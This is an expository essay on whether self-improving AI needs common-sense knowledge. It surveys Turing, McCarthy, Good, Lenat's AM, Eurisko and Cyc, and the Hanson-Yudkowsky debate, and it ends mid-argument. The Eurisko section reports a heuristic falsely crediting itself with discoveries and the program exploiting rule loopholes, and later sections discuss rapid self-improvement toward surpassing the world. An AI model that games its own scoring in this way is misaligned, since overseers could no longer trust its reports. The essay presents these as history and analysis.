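# Whether self-improving AI could reach general intelligence without common-sense knowledge

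## The question and its terms

Common-sense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about everyday objects, people, time and causes, but seldom states. AI researchers have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a machine needs it. Some hold that a machine must acquire a vast stock of such knowledge before it can be generally intelligent. Others hold that a system able to improve itself could skip this step, or rebuild for itself whatever knowledge it turned out to need. "Generally intelligent" here means able to do or learn a very wide range of tasks, though how wide, and whether humans set the range, is disputed.

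Suppose a cat pushes a glass of water off a table. Anyone who hears this expects the glass to fall and perhaps break, because they know many things the sentence leaves out. A glass holds together as it moves, and it falls once the table no longer supports it. The floor is below the table and will stop it. Glass is brittle, so it may break after it falls, though a thick carpet may save it. The water will spread, and any splinters could cut bare feet. The owner will be annoyed, but less so at the cat than at a guest who did the same thing, and will probably fetch a cloth.

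People don't normally state common-sense facts to each other. Douglas Lenat, who led Cyc, a decades-long effort to write common sense into a computer by hand, treated this as a characteristic of common-sense knowledge. Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, quote his remark that stating such facts to another person would "likely be confusing or insulting". One of his examples is that you have to be awake to eat. Textbooks and children's encyclopedias leave such facts out.

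### What counts as common-sense knowledge

Gunning's *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018), written for DARPA, the US military's research agency, divided this background into common facts, intuitive physics and intuitive psychology. The facts are the part that people can easily put into sentences, such as "lemons are sour" or "to open a door, you usually have to turn the knob".

Intuitive physics is closer to a practical skill. On the theory of cognition that Gunning favours, a person deciding whether an elephant can fit through a doorway probably runs a quick mental simulation. Babies have some of this skill before they can speak. Gunning describes a study in which infants of four to twelve months watch videos of objects while a webcam records their faces. Researchers look for surprise when an object breaks a rule, for instance by moving when nothing has touched it.

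Ordinary knowledge of people can be intricate. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, analyse the scene in *The Godfather* in which a film producer finds his horse's severed head in his bed. Tom Hagen, who planned it, foresaw that the producer would realise Hagen had arranged it to show that he could just as easily have the producer killed. Viewers understand this at once, even though they met the characters only minutes earlier.

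Having common-sense knowledge is different from being able to use it. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that picks up a cracked wine glass. If the robot has the sentence "cracked glasses leak" in its memory but pours the wine anyway, it has the relevant knowledge but lacks common sense. For this reason, Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, define common sense as the ability to make "effective use of ordinary, everyday, experiential knowledge" for practical ends. Davis (2012), in *Commonsense Reasoning*, includes both what every schoolchild knows and the methods for drawing the obvious inferences from it. The dispute about self-improvement is mainly about the knowledge, but a system that couldn't use what it knew would not settle the dispute.

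The line between common sense and book learning is vague, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. Do and colleagues examined two well-known question sets built to test common sense in machines. They estimated that 27% of the questions in CommonsenseQA (±9 points) and 56% in CommonsenseQA 2.0 (±10 points) require another kind of knowledge. One item in the newer set, for example, is about whether electrons are smaller than mesons. In their analysis, the best signs that knowledge was common sense were that a person could acquire it from experience and that it rests only on mutual belief. The language models they tested, now several generations old, scored 4 to 7 points lower on the questions that did need common sense. The gap and the samples were small, but a high score on a "common sense" test may partly reflect knowledge of trivia.

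### Three senses of self-improvement

Self-improvement is a process in which a system's own output makes it more capable. Writers use the word for at least three different things.

The mildest form of self-improvement is learning more. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position. It also stored past games so that it could avoid repeating a losing line of play. The program gained knowledge this way, but it kept the learning method Samuel had written. In *Programs with Common Sense*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1960) used it to show how much machines still lacked.

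A system may also improve the way it learns, so that it needs less experience to learn each new subject. Such gains can shrink until they stop. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the next 3%, and soon further passes would make it no faster.

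A system may also design a successor, a different system that serves the same goals better and is a better designer. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for processes in which the system "gets better at getting better". On his account, inventing a faster kind of memory might qualify, but buying more memory would not. He also notes that a new version of a general-purpose system may get better in one area and worse in another, which makes it hard to say that the system has improved.

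If self-improvement means learning more, it is the same thing as accumulating common-sense knowledge, whoever does the learning, so it cannot avoid that accumulation. If it means getting better at learning, it could shorten the accumulation, possibly by a lot. If it means designing a successor, the successor still needs common-sense knowledge, which it must get either from its designer or from somewhere else.

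### Three readings of "without"

The phrase "without common-sense knowledge" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the system neither starts with this knowledge nor acquires it later, which this report calls the *absent* reading. Such a system might prove theorems and lay out circuits but lack the knowledge that a dropped glass breaks. Whether it is generally intelligent depends almost entirely on which tasks general intelligence is taken to require.

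On the *self-taught* reading, the system starts without common-sense knowledge and works it out through its own observation, action or reasoning. In self-play, a well-known related technique, a system makes its own training material by playing against itself or setting itself problems, so it does not need records of what people did.

Every learner, even a self-taught system, has an inductive bias, which is the set of assumptions that make it prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. Suppose three glasses have fallen and broken, all in one kitchen and all on weekdays. "Glasses break when they fall" fits the cases, and so does "things break in this kitchen on weekdays". The learner can favour one over the other only by using an assumption it already has. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) describes the view of sceptics about general learning that a stronger bias makes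 learning faster but narrows its range. A system can therefore begin without common-sense knowledge, but it still needs assumptions, and it is not clear which helpful assumptions should count as common sense.

On the *inherited* reading, the system absorbs the knowledge from human text, without anyone entering it by hand. Today's language models do this during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, in which a model usually learns to predict the next piece of human-written text. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) points out that common-sense knowledge is often implicit, so a system that learns from text cannot count on finding it there. But what people write still reflects facts they leave unstated. For example, a story in which a glass falls and somebody goes for a broom implies that glass breaks, although no sentence says so. How much common-sense knowledge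 a model can recover this way has to be tested by experiment.

In a DARPA paper, Gunning proposed trying two of these routes side by side: one system would learn from experience, like a child, and another would read the Web, like a research librarian. One route could succeed while the other fails. If a language model shows excellent common sense, that supports a "yes" on the inherited reading but has little bearing on the self-taught one, because the model learned from what people had observed and written down. A program that masters a board game by self-play has taught itself a great deal, but nothing about everyday things such as kitchens.

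### Early proposals, 1950 to 1965

Turing (1950) guessed that about a billion binary digits of storage would be enough for a machine to play the imitation game, his test in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years to write a program of that size, even if they threw nothing away, and he thought that "some more expeditious method seems desirable".

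Turing proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program. He did not expect the first attempt to succeed, so the experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. This would work like natural selection but faster, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can often think of a remedy. Turing left open how much to build in, and his options included the simplest possible machine and one with a complete system of logical inference.

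Turing's child machine is often remembered for its comparison to a blank notebook, but it also depended on teaching, which he expected to take about as much work as educating a human child. He argued that rewards and punishments alone would not be enough, because if the teacher has no other channel, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. The machine therefore needed a language in which its teacher could tell it things. It would have no built-in common sense, but it would still rely on human knowledge. This fits the inherited reading, except that the knowledge comes from a teacher instead of text. Turing taught a small version of the machine a few things, but he did not consider the experiment a real success.

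McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) listed self-improvement fifth among the seven topics in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine will probably do things that deserve the name of self-improvement, that some schemes for this exist and merit study, and that the question can probably be studied in the abstract. In that item, they describe self-improvement as something an intelligent machine does and do not offer it as the way to get one.

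McCarthy presented his own plan a few years later, at a 1958 conference in Teddington, England. His paper, which became *Programs with Common Sense*, proposed a program called the Advice Taker. Users would improve its behaviour simply by making statements to it, and it would draw the consequences. He defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it is told and what it already knows.

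McCarthy's long-term aim was a program that learns from experience as well as people do. He argued that before a program could learn something, it had to be capable of being told it. Random trial and error could in principle produce any behaviour, but useful behaviours are rare among the possible ones. A small change in an idea, such as grasping a new strategic principle in checkers, also doesn't correspond to a small change in a wiring diagram or a list of machine instructions. A learner therefore needs a way of representing behaviour in which interesting changes are simple, and language was the only way McCarthy knew to express such abstractions.

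McCarthy's own remarks on genetics point to a weakness in the argument. Genes are not a language anyone speaks, yet small genetic changes produce interesting changes in animals, and he admitted that he found it very hard to see how. If one such representation exists, a learning machine might have another, and then it could learn things that nobody could have told it. His requirements for a human-level system also go beyond instruction. He wrote that nearly everything in the system must be open to improvement, including "the improving mechanism".

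To show the Advice Taker at work he took a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program starts from sixteen premises, by McCarthy's count. Some are particular facts: the desk is at home, so is the car, and home and airport are in the same county. Others are general rules, such as the one for walking:

$$walkable(x),\ at(y,x),\ at(z,x),\ at(I,y) \rightarrow can(go(y,z,walking))$$

In words, if *y* and *z* are both within a walkable place *x*, and I am at *y*, then I can walk from *y* to *z*. The program would deduce from these premises that the man should walk to the car. McCarthy maintained that a machine as good as a human at finding its way around would already have all the premises in memory except the goal and the man's present position.

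The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel challenged that claim in the discussion. If it meant only that a machine must have a human's knowledge to behave like a human, he argued, it was hardly worth saying. The hard part was how a machine with "countless millions of facts" would pick out the few that matter. He also thought the sixteen premises were far from enough, since they left out the time of the flight, the distance, the speed of the car and the possibility that a taxi would be cheaper.

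McCarthy conceded that practical problems would need a more complex model, but he thought that the simple one already contained the conceptual difficulties and that solving them would make the rest easy. He also explained why he had left out statements such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport". With $n$ known places there would be $n(n-1)/2$ of them, or 4,950 for a hundred places. Nobody memorizes that many, so people must produce them from rules when they need them. This is a good argument against treating common sense as one long list, but it doesn't explain where the rules come from, and McCarthy wrote the ones in his example himself.

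The Advice Taker influenced research on planning and knowledge representation, but in Hall's judgement it never showed the general learning it was designed for. In 2007 he wrote that the early attempts at general systems either learned from experience only within a fixed area or were general but "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Sceptics came to speak of the "bootstrap fallacy", the mistaken belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit. Hall thought the sceptics had generalised too far from weak systems.

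The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of self-improvement in the successor sense in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the future of AI, takes Good's paragraph making this argument as his starting point. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, also quotes Good's forecast that the machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century.

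Good's forecast failed, but that does not affect his argument, which starts from a machine that surpasses people in *all* intellectual activities. Such a machine already understands what happens to the glass and what the horse's head means, so Good's premise includes the common-sense knowledge whose necessity is in question. He also wrote that the designers of the first such machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, so he did not expect it to bootstrap itself from nothing. Yampolskiy reports that some later writers have gone further, arguing that recursive self-improvement requires above-human ability to start. If they are right, a machine cannot reach human ability through recursive self-improvement.

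## Why Lenat concluded that knowledge must come first

Douglas Lenat, who later led Cyc, built two self-improving programs, AM and Eurisko, whereas Good and the other early writers had no such machine to examine. Both programs made a promising start and then ran out of things to discover, and Lenat spent years working out why. He concluded that they had started with too little knowledge and that better methods would not make up for this. Much of the later case for putting common sense first comes from his experience with these two programs.

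### AM and the rediscovery of arithmetic

AM, Lenat's doctoral project at Stanford, was a program that proposed new mathematical concepts and conjectures but could not prove anything. According to *AM* (Lenat, 1976), the program started with 115 simple ideas about sets, such as union, deletion and equality, and had no concept of number. It stored each idea as a record with about 25 slots, or "facets", for things like the definition, examples, generalisations and a score for how worthwhile the concept seemed. Most facets were empty at the start, and all AM did was fill them in or create new concepts, which came with empty facets of their own.

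About 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, guided this work. One was to generalise a concept when AM had found very few examples of it, since a slightly looser concept might be more interesting. Another was to create a new concept for the overlap when two concepts shared some of their examples. A third was to look at extreme cases.

AM's heuristics proposed tasks and added them to an agenda, along with reasons for doing them. AM computed each task's priority from its reasons, so a task rose in the ranking if a second heuristic proposed it for a different reason. The program took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics until it had used up the time and memory that the task's reasons justified, and then returned to the agenda. Its only goal was to work on the task with the highest priority, and it had no target theorem.

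Lenat's record of one session shows how AM reached prime numbers. It had just defined the divisors of a number and worked out 26 examples. The rule about extreme cases then led it to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, and only the number 1 had exactly one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors and 11 with three, and all 11 were perfect squares. AM found that their square roots all had exactly two divisors. Because this link was unexpected, AM raised the interest score of "numbers with two divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told AM to call these numbers primes. Some tasks later AM conjectured that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, which is the fundamental theorem of arithmetic. It also arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

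AM found so few pairs of equal sets that it loosened "equal" to "the same size", and it built the natural numbers on that relation. It reached multiplication in four separate ways and gave it a high score when all four agreed.

AM discovered no mathematics by itself that was new to mathematicians. Its number theory stopped short of mastering remainders, greatest common divisors or powers. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive with those, so the heuristics also worked outside set theory. But its performance got worse the further it moved from the concepts it had started with. Lenat thought that heuristics are often "compiled hindsight". AM could create the concept of a prime, but not the rules of thumb that a person picks up by working with primes for years, so it had to go on using rules that Lenat had written for simpler concepts.

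### Eurisko, which rewrote its own heuristics

The obvious remedy was to let the program discover heuristics too. Eurisko, which Lenat developed from 1976 onwards, stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. This was an attempt at self-improvement, meaning that the program would get better at learning.

Lenat describes one such modification in *EURISKO* (1983). A heuristic called H12 had succeeded many times, so another heuristic recommended generalising it. Eurisko replaced an "and" with an "or" in the test that decided when H12 might be relevant. The new version passed that first test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It then tracked how well those rules worked, and one that lasted was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's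 conditions.

Eurisko became famous for playing in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, a war game in which players spent an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules, and then fought each other. Lenat typed in 146 concepts describing the ships, weapons and rules. Nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. Eurisko started with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships, varied the design, simulated battles between the variants and looked for general principles that would explain why the winner had won. It found, for example, that the best choice was usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

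Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missiles. In a typical tournament battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost 5, which left 81 against 15. By the end of the fifth exchange, the opponent had no ships left. Eurisko won the 1981 tournament. The organisers changed the rules to block its tricks, and it won again in 1982 with a fast, unarmoured fleet.

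Lenat helped Eurisko achieve these wins. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, and roughly every 12 hours he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone.

The tournament is awkward evidence for Lenat, who would soon argue that machines need common sense. Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. Most human players designed fleets by analogy with real ones, but Eurisko had few preconceptions about what a good fleet looked like. Lenat credited its success partly to this "absence of common sense knowledge".

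So a system can do better than people because it lacks their everyday assumptions, at least where a rulebook covers everything that can happen. Eurisko could check any idea by simulating a battle. Lenat thought automated discovery required some way to run experiments like this, but he also saw that a program experimenting in a simulation of Newton's physics might discover Newton's laws but could never discover Einstein's.

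Eurisko's ability to change its own code caused strange failures. One of the first heuristics it created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, close to the maximum, and Lenat at first could not see why. Whenever Eurisko made a high-scoring conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. Heuristics could change any part of the program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat finally set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

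The gains from self-modification were modest. Eurisko sometimes sped up its own code by replacing a slower test with a faster one, but whenever it changed the code that controlled its overall operation, it introduced a bug. In elementary mathematics, it considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours. Two hundred proved interesting, including 11 useful heuristics, but it found no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

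### Why they worked, and why they stopped

Lenat and Brown (1983) concluded in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM was limited because it could not discover strong new heuristics for the fields it opened up. They also found that its early success owed a good deal to luck. AM defined each concept with a short program in the language Lisp and made new concepts by editing these programs. For instance, its definition of a set of sets checked that a thing was a set and that each of its elements was a set. Changing "set" to "list" in both places produced another meaningful concept. Common mathematical functions are short when written in Lisp, so a small random change to one often produced another.

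Many heuristics had a condition or an action that ran to more than a page of Lisp, and a random change to code that long nearly always ruins it. AM's own definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page as it ran, so fewer and fewer of its changes worked. In Eurisko, Lenat split each heuristic into dozens of small slots. This shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful results again.

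On this account, AM contained more mathematical knowledge than its list of 115 concepts suggests. Some of that knowledge was in the choice of Lisp. Lenat and Brown conceded that more of it was in the code for seemingly simple notions such as "similar to" and "not often". Lenat also came to see little significance in AM's discovery of arithmetic, because he had given the program the concept of a bag. A bag is a collection in which the same item can occur more than once, and it is a natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

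Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna published a harsher assessment in 1984. They found that the thesis's claims about AM did not match its detailed descriptions. The program's control procedure seemed to be more complicated than "take the task with the highest priority", and the thesis described many of the heuristics so vaguely that nobody could have programmed them from the text. Because Lenat had not published the code, readers could not tell whether AM's results came from the heuristics, as he claimed, or from some part of the program he had not described. Lenat and Brown replied that most of the complaints came from misreading and that the missing code was trivial, but they admitted some real inconsistencies and agreed that Lenat should have provided the code. It turned up in a Stanford archive only after his death.

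One of Lenat's own experiments adds to the doubt. When AM alternated between the top-ranked task on its agenda and a random one, it slowed down only by a factor of two. The ranking made AM look like a sensible researcher, but it contributed less to the output than a reader of the thesis would expect.

Other researchers drew different lessons. Dietterich, a machine learning specialist, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would show what caused its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, gave Lenat more credit for follow-up, noting that most AI projects disappear after a few good examples, while Lenat kept trying to explain what had gone wrong with his. But Haase acknowledged that the "automated super-mathematicians" AM had seemed to promise never appeared. Lenat was unusually candid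 in his explanations, but other researchers mostly could not check them.

### The knowledge-first hypothesis

In 1983 Lenat considered the right way of representing knowledge even more necessary than new heuristics. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) instead blamed the small amount of knowledge that AM and Eurisko started with. They thought the programs probably had enough methods, and compared them to a campfire that dies out because it is too small and too far from the nearest trees. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, and had hoped it would be the need for new representations. He now believed that a program needed a large part of what everyone knows before it could go on learning by itself.

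Edward Feigenbaum brought to the argument his experience with expert systems, programs that solve specialist problems using rules taken from human experts. He had helped to build Dendral, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, the number of structures that Dendral had to consider fell as its builders gave it more chemical knowledge:

| Knowledge added | Structures left |
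|---|---|
| Geometry of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences of the atoms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

No plausible increase in computing speed would have helped as much. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew their "Knowledge Principle" from cases like this. The principle is that a program performs a task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task.

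But expert systems failed badly outside their specialities. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might conclude that a rusty old car had measles. People cope better with unfamiliar cases because they can fall back on more general knowledge or find an analogy in a distant field. If somebody drills a hole through the base of a milling machine, for example, most people realise that the machine can still work on large parts but not on small ones that would fall through. Lenat and Feigenbaum inferred that intelligence in unexpected situations needs very broad knowledge, including common sense. They were less sure of this than of the Knowledge Principle.

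Lenat and Feigenbaum then applied the same reasoning to learning, which is also a task and so should also depend on knowledge. A learner has to judge which of its new generalisations are worth pursuing, and it can do that only by relating them to what it already knows. It therefore learns things close to its existing knowledge, and the more it knows, the more such things there are. A system that knows very little will learn slowly and so continue to know little, which they called a Catch-22. They drew a curve on which the rate of discovery climbs ever more steeply as knowledge grows, and placed every program built by then, including AM and Eurisko, at the flat left end.

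Human babies seem to be a counterexample, since they start with almost nothing and learn a great deal. Lenat and Feigenbaum answered that nobody knows what babies start with. Evolution has given them brains suited to learning the simple facts that are worth learning, and eyes that pick out edges, shapes and motion before they learn anything. The answer is fair, but it weakens the case for common-sense *facts*. If good learning machinery lets babies learn without starting from such facts, a machine might be able to do the same.

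The curve did not rest on measurements either. Dendral showed that knowledge cuts down a search, but chemists had supplied that knowledge, and the example involved no learning. AM and Eurisko did learn, but both stopped, and Lenat had by then given three explanations for why: too few new heuristics, an unsuitable representation and too little knowledge. The direct way to choose among them would have been to give Eurisko ten times as many facts, change nothing else and see whether it learned faster. Lenat instead set out to build the store of facts.

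### Cyc

Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The plan he and Feigenbaum published three years later had three stages. First, people would enter a large, broad body of knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough to understand ordinary text, it would add knowledge faster by reading. After it had absorbed what humans already knew, it would make its own discoveries. They thought the first two stages might take about a decade each and produce a system with human breadth and depth of knowledge.

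Cyc's staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence, looking less for the facts stated than for what the writer had assumed readers knew. For example, if an article mentioned that coke is consumed in turning ore into metal, they might enter that coke and ore must be worth less than the metal, then generalise that the products of commercial processes are more valuable than what goes into them. They also looked at what readers fill in between sentences, such as events that a history article skips, and at the questions anyone should be able to answer after reading the article. To enter something new, they usually copied a similar record and edited it, which helped keep the work of many people consistent.

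Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that common sense would take about a million records, each describing one concept. They reached this figure in several ways. One was to assume 30 records for each of 30,000 encyclopedia articles, which gives 900,000. Another used Marvin Minsky's estimate that people add four items an hour to long-term memory, which gives 800,000 over the 200,000 hours from birth to age 21. They expected the work to take about 200 person-years of labour over a decade and to cost $50 million. They also thought that 20 to 50% of the records might be enough.

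Lenat knew it was a gamble. The profile *DOUG LENAT* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2–10% chance of dramatically affecting how the world works should take it.

Cyc grew to about 30 million assertions and took around $200 million and 2,000 years of labour, four times the predicted money and ten times the predicted labour. (The 30 million assertions are not directly comparable with the million records, because one record can contain many assertions.) Lenat announced several times that the switch to learning by reading was close, but it never happened. Cycorp, the company that took over the project, survived on military and later commercial contracts, which was an achievement for a small firm. Its known commercial products did much the same as ordinary expert systems and database tools, and there is no evidence that common sense gave them an advantage. Few researchers outside the company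 used Cyc, and it has no record of results on public benchmarks. By 2025, four decades after it began, there was no public sign that it was approaching general intelligence. The secrecy around the project makes it hard to say exactly where the plan failed.

### What Cyc knew

Yudkowsky thought Cyc had a more basic problem than slow data entry. In 2008, after the economist Robin Hanson defended Cyc on the blog Overcoming Bias as a knowledge base of unrivalled size and integration, Yudkowsky proposed testing what a program could still do if all its English names were replaced with meaningless symbols. The chess program Deep Blue would play exactly as well as before. In Cyc, a statement that glass is brittle would become something like G17(G18, G19). Yudkowsky allowed that Cyc might still be able to count and to check some simple sets of axioms for consistency. He argued that everything else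 was fake knowledge, because the meaning of "glass" had been in the minds of the people reading the screen.

The best reply is that Cyc never used the English names either. It would reach the same conclusions in the new symbols, so the test cannot show that Cyc loses anything. The important question is whether the symbols stand for anything in the world, and a large enough web of statements could narrow that down. For example, G18 breaks when it falls on a hard surface, lets light through and can hold water, and people drink from things made of it. An outsider with thousands of such statements might work out what G18 is, much as scholars have deciphered dead scripts. If somebody also connected a few symbols to a camera or a price list, the links between symbols would help to fix the meanings of the rest.

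This reply defends the idea of a knowledge base better than it defends Cyc. AM and Eurisko both pass Yudkowsky's test in their own small worlds. AM was investigating numbers with two divisors before anyone gave its concept the name "primes", and it could use its definition to check whether any given number was one. Eurisko's record for a weapon called the energy gun included tables of its chances of hitting, and the weapon's score dropped from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made it useless. In both programs, using a symbol led to results that could prove the program wrong. Cyc could detect that two of its statements about glass contradicted each other, but it could not test either one by dropping a glass. If its staff had entered a mistake that was consistent with its other statements, more reasoning would not have exposed it.

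Cyc's failure counts most heavily against the idea that people can write down common sense as logical statements, and that a machine will then understand text well enough to take over the job. The labour estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, and Cyc still did not understand text well after people had entered the statements. Language models have since learned from text without a hand-built knowledge base, so the first stage of the plan was unnecessary.

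The evidence against the claim that knowledge speeds learning is weaker. Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected learning to speed up sharply once the knowledge base reached a certain size. Cyc seems to have grown well past that size without this happening, which should lower confidence in the claim somewhat. But for nearly all of Cyc's history, people supplied its knowledge, and it never had a working learner whose speed anyone could measure as the knowledge base grew. AM and Eurisko did have working learners, but they stalled when they had used up what Lenat had given them. His programs could not show whether a much better learner would have stalled at the same point.

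## The argument that a better learner can skip the accumulation

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed for years about whether a much better learner would have stalled where Lenat's programs did. They argued on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and in person in 2011. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden, local jump in ability, in which one small project's AI improves itself within weeks or even hours until it surpasses the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected something like this eventually. Hanson thought it possible but unlikely, largely because he thought intelligence depends on a huge stock of knowledge that a newcomer could not quickly replace.

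### Content and architecture

Hanson divided a mind into architecture (its overall design, including how it learns) and content (the facts, routines and strategies it has picked up). He thought a mind's abilities came mostly from its content, and compared a mind to New York. Somebody could build a city in the desert with better streets, subways and pipes, but few people would move there, because New York is valuable mainly for the people already in it and the many specific things they do. Similarly, a well-designed machine that knew nothing would lack most of what makes a mind useful.

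Hanson had two other reasons. Lenat, who built Eurisko, the self-improving program that Yudkowsky most admired, had concluded that it ran out of knowledge. And economists who study innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Big, widely useful ideas are rare, and they usually need many small ones to make them work. Hanson saw no reason why intelligence, which covers nearly every mental task, should be an exception.

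Yudkowsky thought that a few insights into design could outweigh a lot of content. In 2011 he guessed that about ten more would be enough, each as important as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes. He argued that the brain's design cannot be very complicated, because it has to fit into the genome. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk, and by his count it has some 30,000 genes for the whole body.

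The genome's size is a good argument against the idea that people are born with most of what they know. A fairly small set of instructions, combined with childhood experience, produces an adult with common sense. But the argument doesn't show how much experience is required or how hard the instructions are to find, and evolution took billions of years to find them.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share about 95% of their DNA and have almost the same brain areas, and he dated their separation to only five million years ago, too recent for evolution to have built much complex new machinery. Chimpanzees know some things that people don't, such as how to draw ants out of a nest with a stick, but they don't outdo people in any branch of science. Yudkowsky concluded that a small improvement in design had outweighed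 millions of years of accumulated content, and that another could outweigh accumulated human knowledge.

Hanson agreed that something important had changed in humans, but he thought it was the ability to pass on culture. Language let people keep what others had discovered, so knowledge could build up outside the genes. If so, the gain might be a one-off. Yudkowsky's scenario requires at least one more improvement of that size, and Hanson saw little sign of one.

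Yudkowsky replied that apes can grow up among humans and still not become scientists. His example was Kanzi, an ape who picked up signs as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother. Hanson answered that most animals won't take orders, and that tame chimpanzees could do many jobs, even in a laboratory. This was a weak answer, because Yudkowsky had asked whether apes could make discoveries. Exposure to human culture is not enough without a brain that can use it.

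Hanson had a better argument from history. Whatever first set humans apart made their abilities grow faster, but it did not immediately let the world support many more of them. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed. They had the brain architecture all that time, but most of the knowledge that now separates a city from a troop of chimpanzees did not yet exist.

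Yudkowsky argued that a machine could shorten the delay by thinking faster. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, whereas his laptop ran at two billion cycles a second. A machine that thought like a person but a million times faster would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds. He estimated that it would get through the time since Socrates in about eight hours, but the correct figure is nearer 21. Speed helps a great deal with anything a machine can work out by thinking, but it helps less with learning how the world behaves, because a glass takes just as long to fall however fast the observer thinks. A machine could watch many glasses at once, but it would need many cameras or somebody else's records.

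### The people in the forest

In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined a group of humans who were given better brains but left in a forest, cut off from everyone else. He predicted that the rest of humanity would still outcompete them because it has accumulated vastly more knowledge.

Hanson's argument is convincing if the improvement is small and the competition is soon, but less so if the forest people learn a thousand times faster than everyone else or have a very long time. His conclusion therefore depends on how much better a learner could be, which he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

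The forest people would also have common sense. They would know that unsupported things fall, that a hungry child cries and that a friend may resent a broken promise. They would lack metallurgy, medicine, law and whatever else societies accumulate over centuries. Hanson's argument is therefore mainly about the knowledge needed to compete with a civilisation, not the knowledge nearly every adult has. If anything, his example assumes that a good enough learner can acquire common sense without a civilisation to supply it. But the learners in his example are human, and they have evolved senses and each other's company.

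Yudkowsky denied that his machine would be isolated. He imagined a team building an AI from a few key insights, after which it "sucks a lot of information off the Internet" and absorbs it very quickly. On this account the machine would learn what humans already know, rather than do without that knowledge or rediscover it. Yudkowsky claimed in 2011 that a better architecture would make this learning fast.

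Hanson accepted that a sudden jump could happen in one case, when somebody first scans a human brain well enough to run a working copy on a computer. Even an almost correct copy would be useless, so the first correct one would bring all the abilities of the original at once. This exception fits his general view, since the copy would get its content from a person.

### Whether learning feeds on itself

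A better learner could also use its ability to improve the way it learns. In his summary of the debate for the same book, Kaj Sotala explains why Yudkowsky expected this to make such a difference. Let $y$ stand for a system's ability. If something outside the system, such as a team of programmers, improves it at a constant rate $m$, then

$$y = mt$$

and ability grows in a straight line. If the system does the improving, and does it better as its ability rises, the simplest equation is

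$$\frac{dy}{dt} = my,$$

and ability that starts at 1 grows as $e^{mt}$. Sotala compares this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond every year and reinvesting it.

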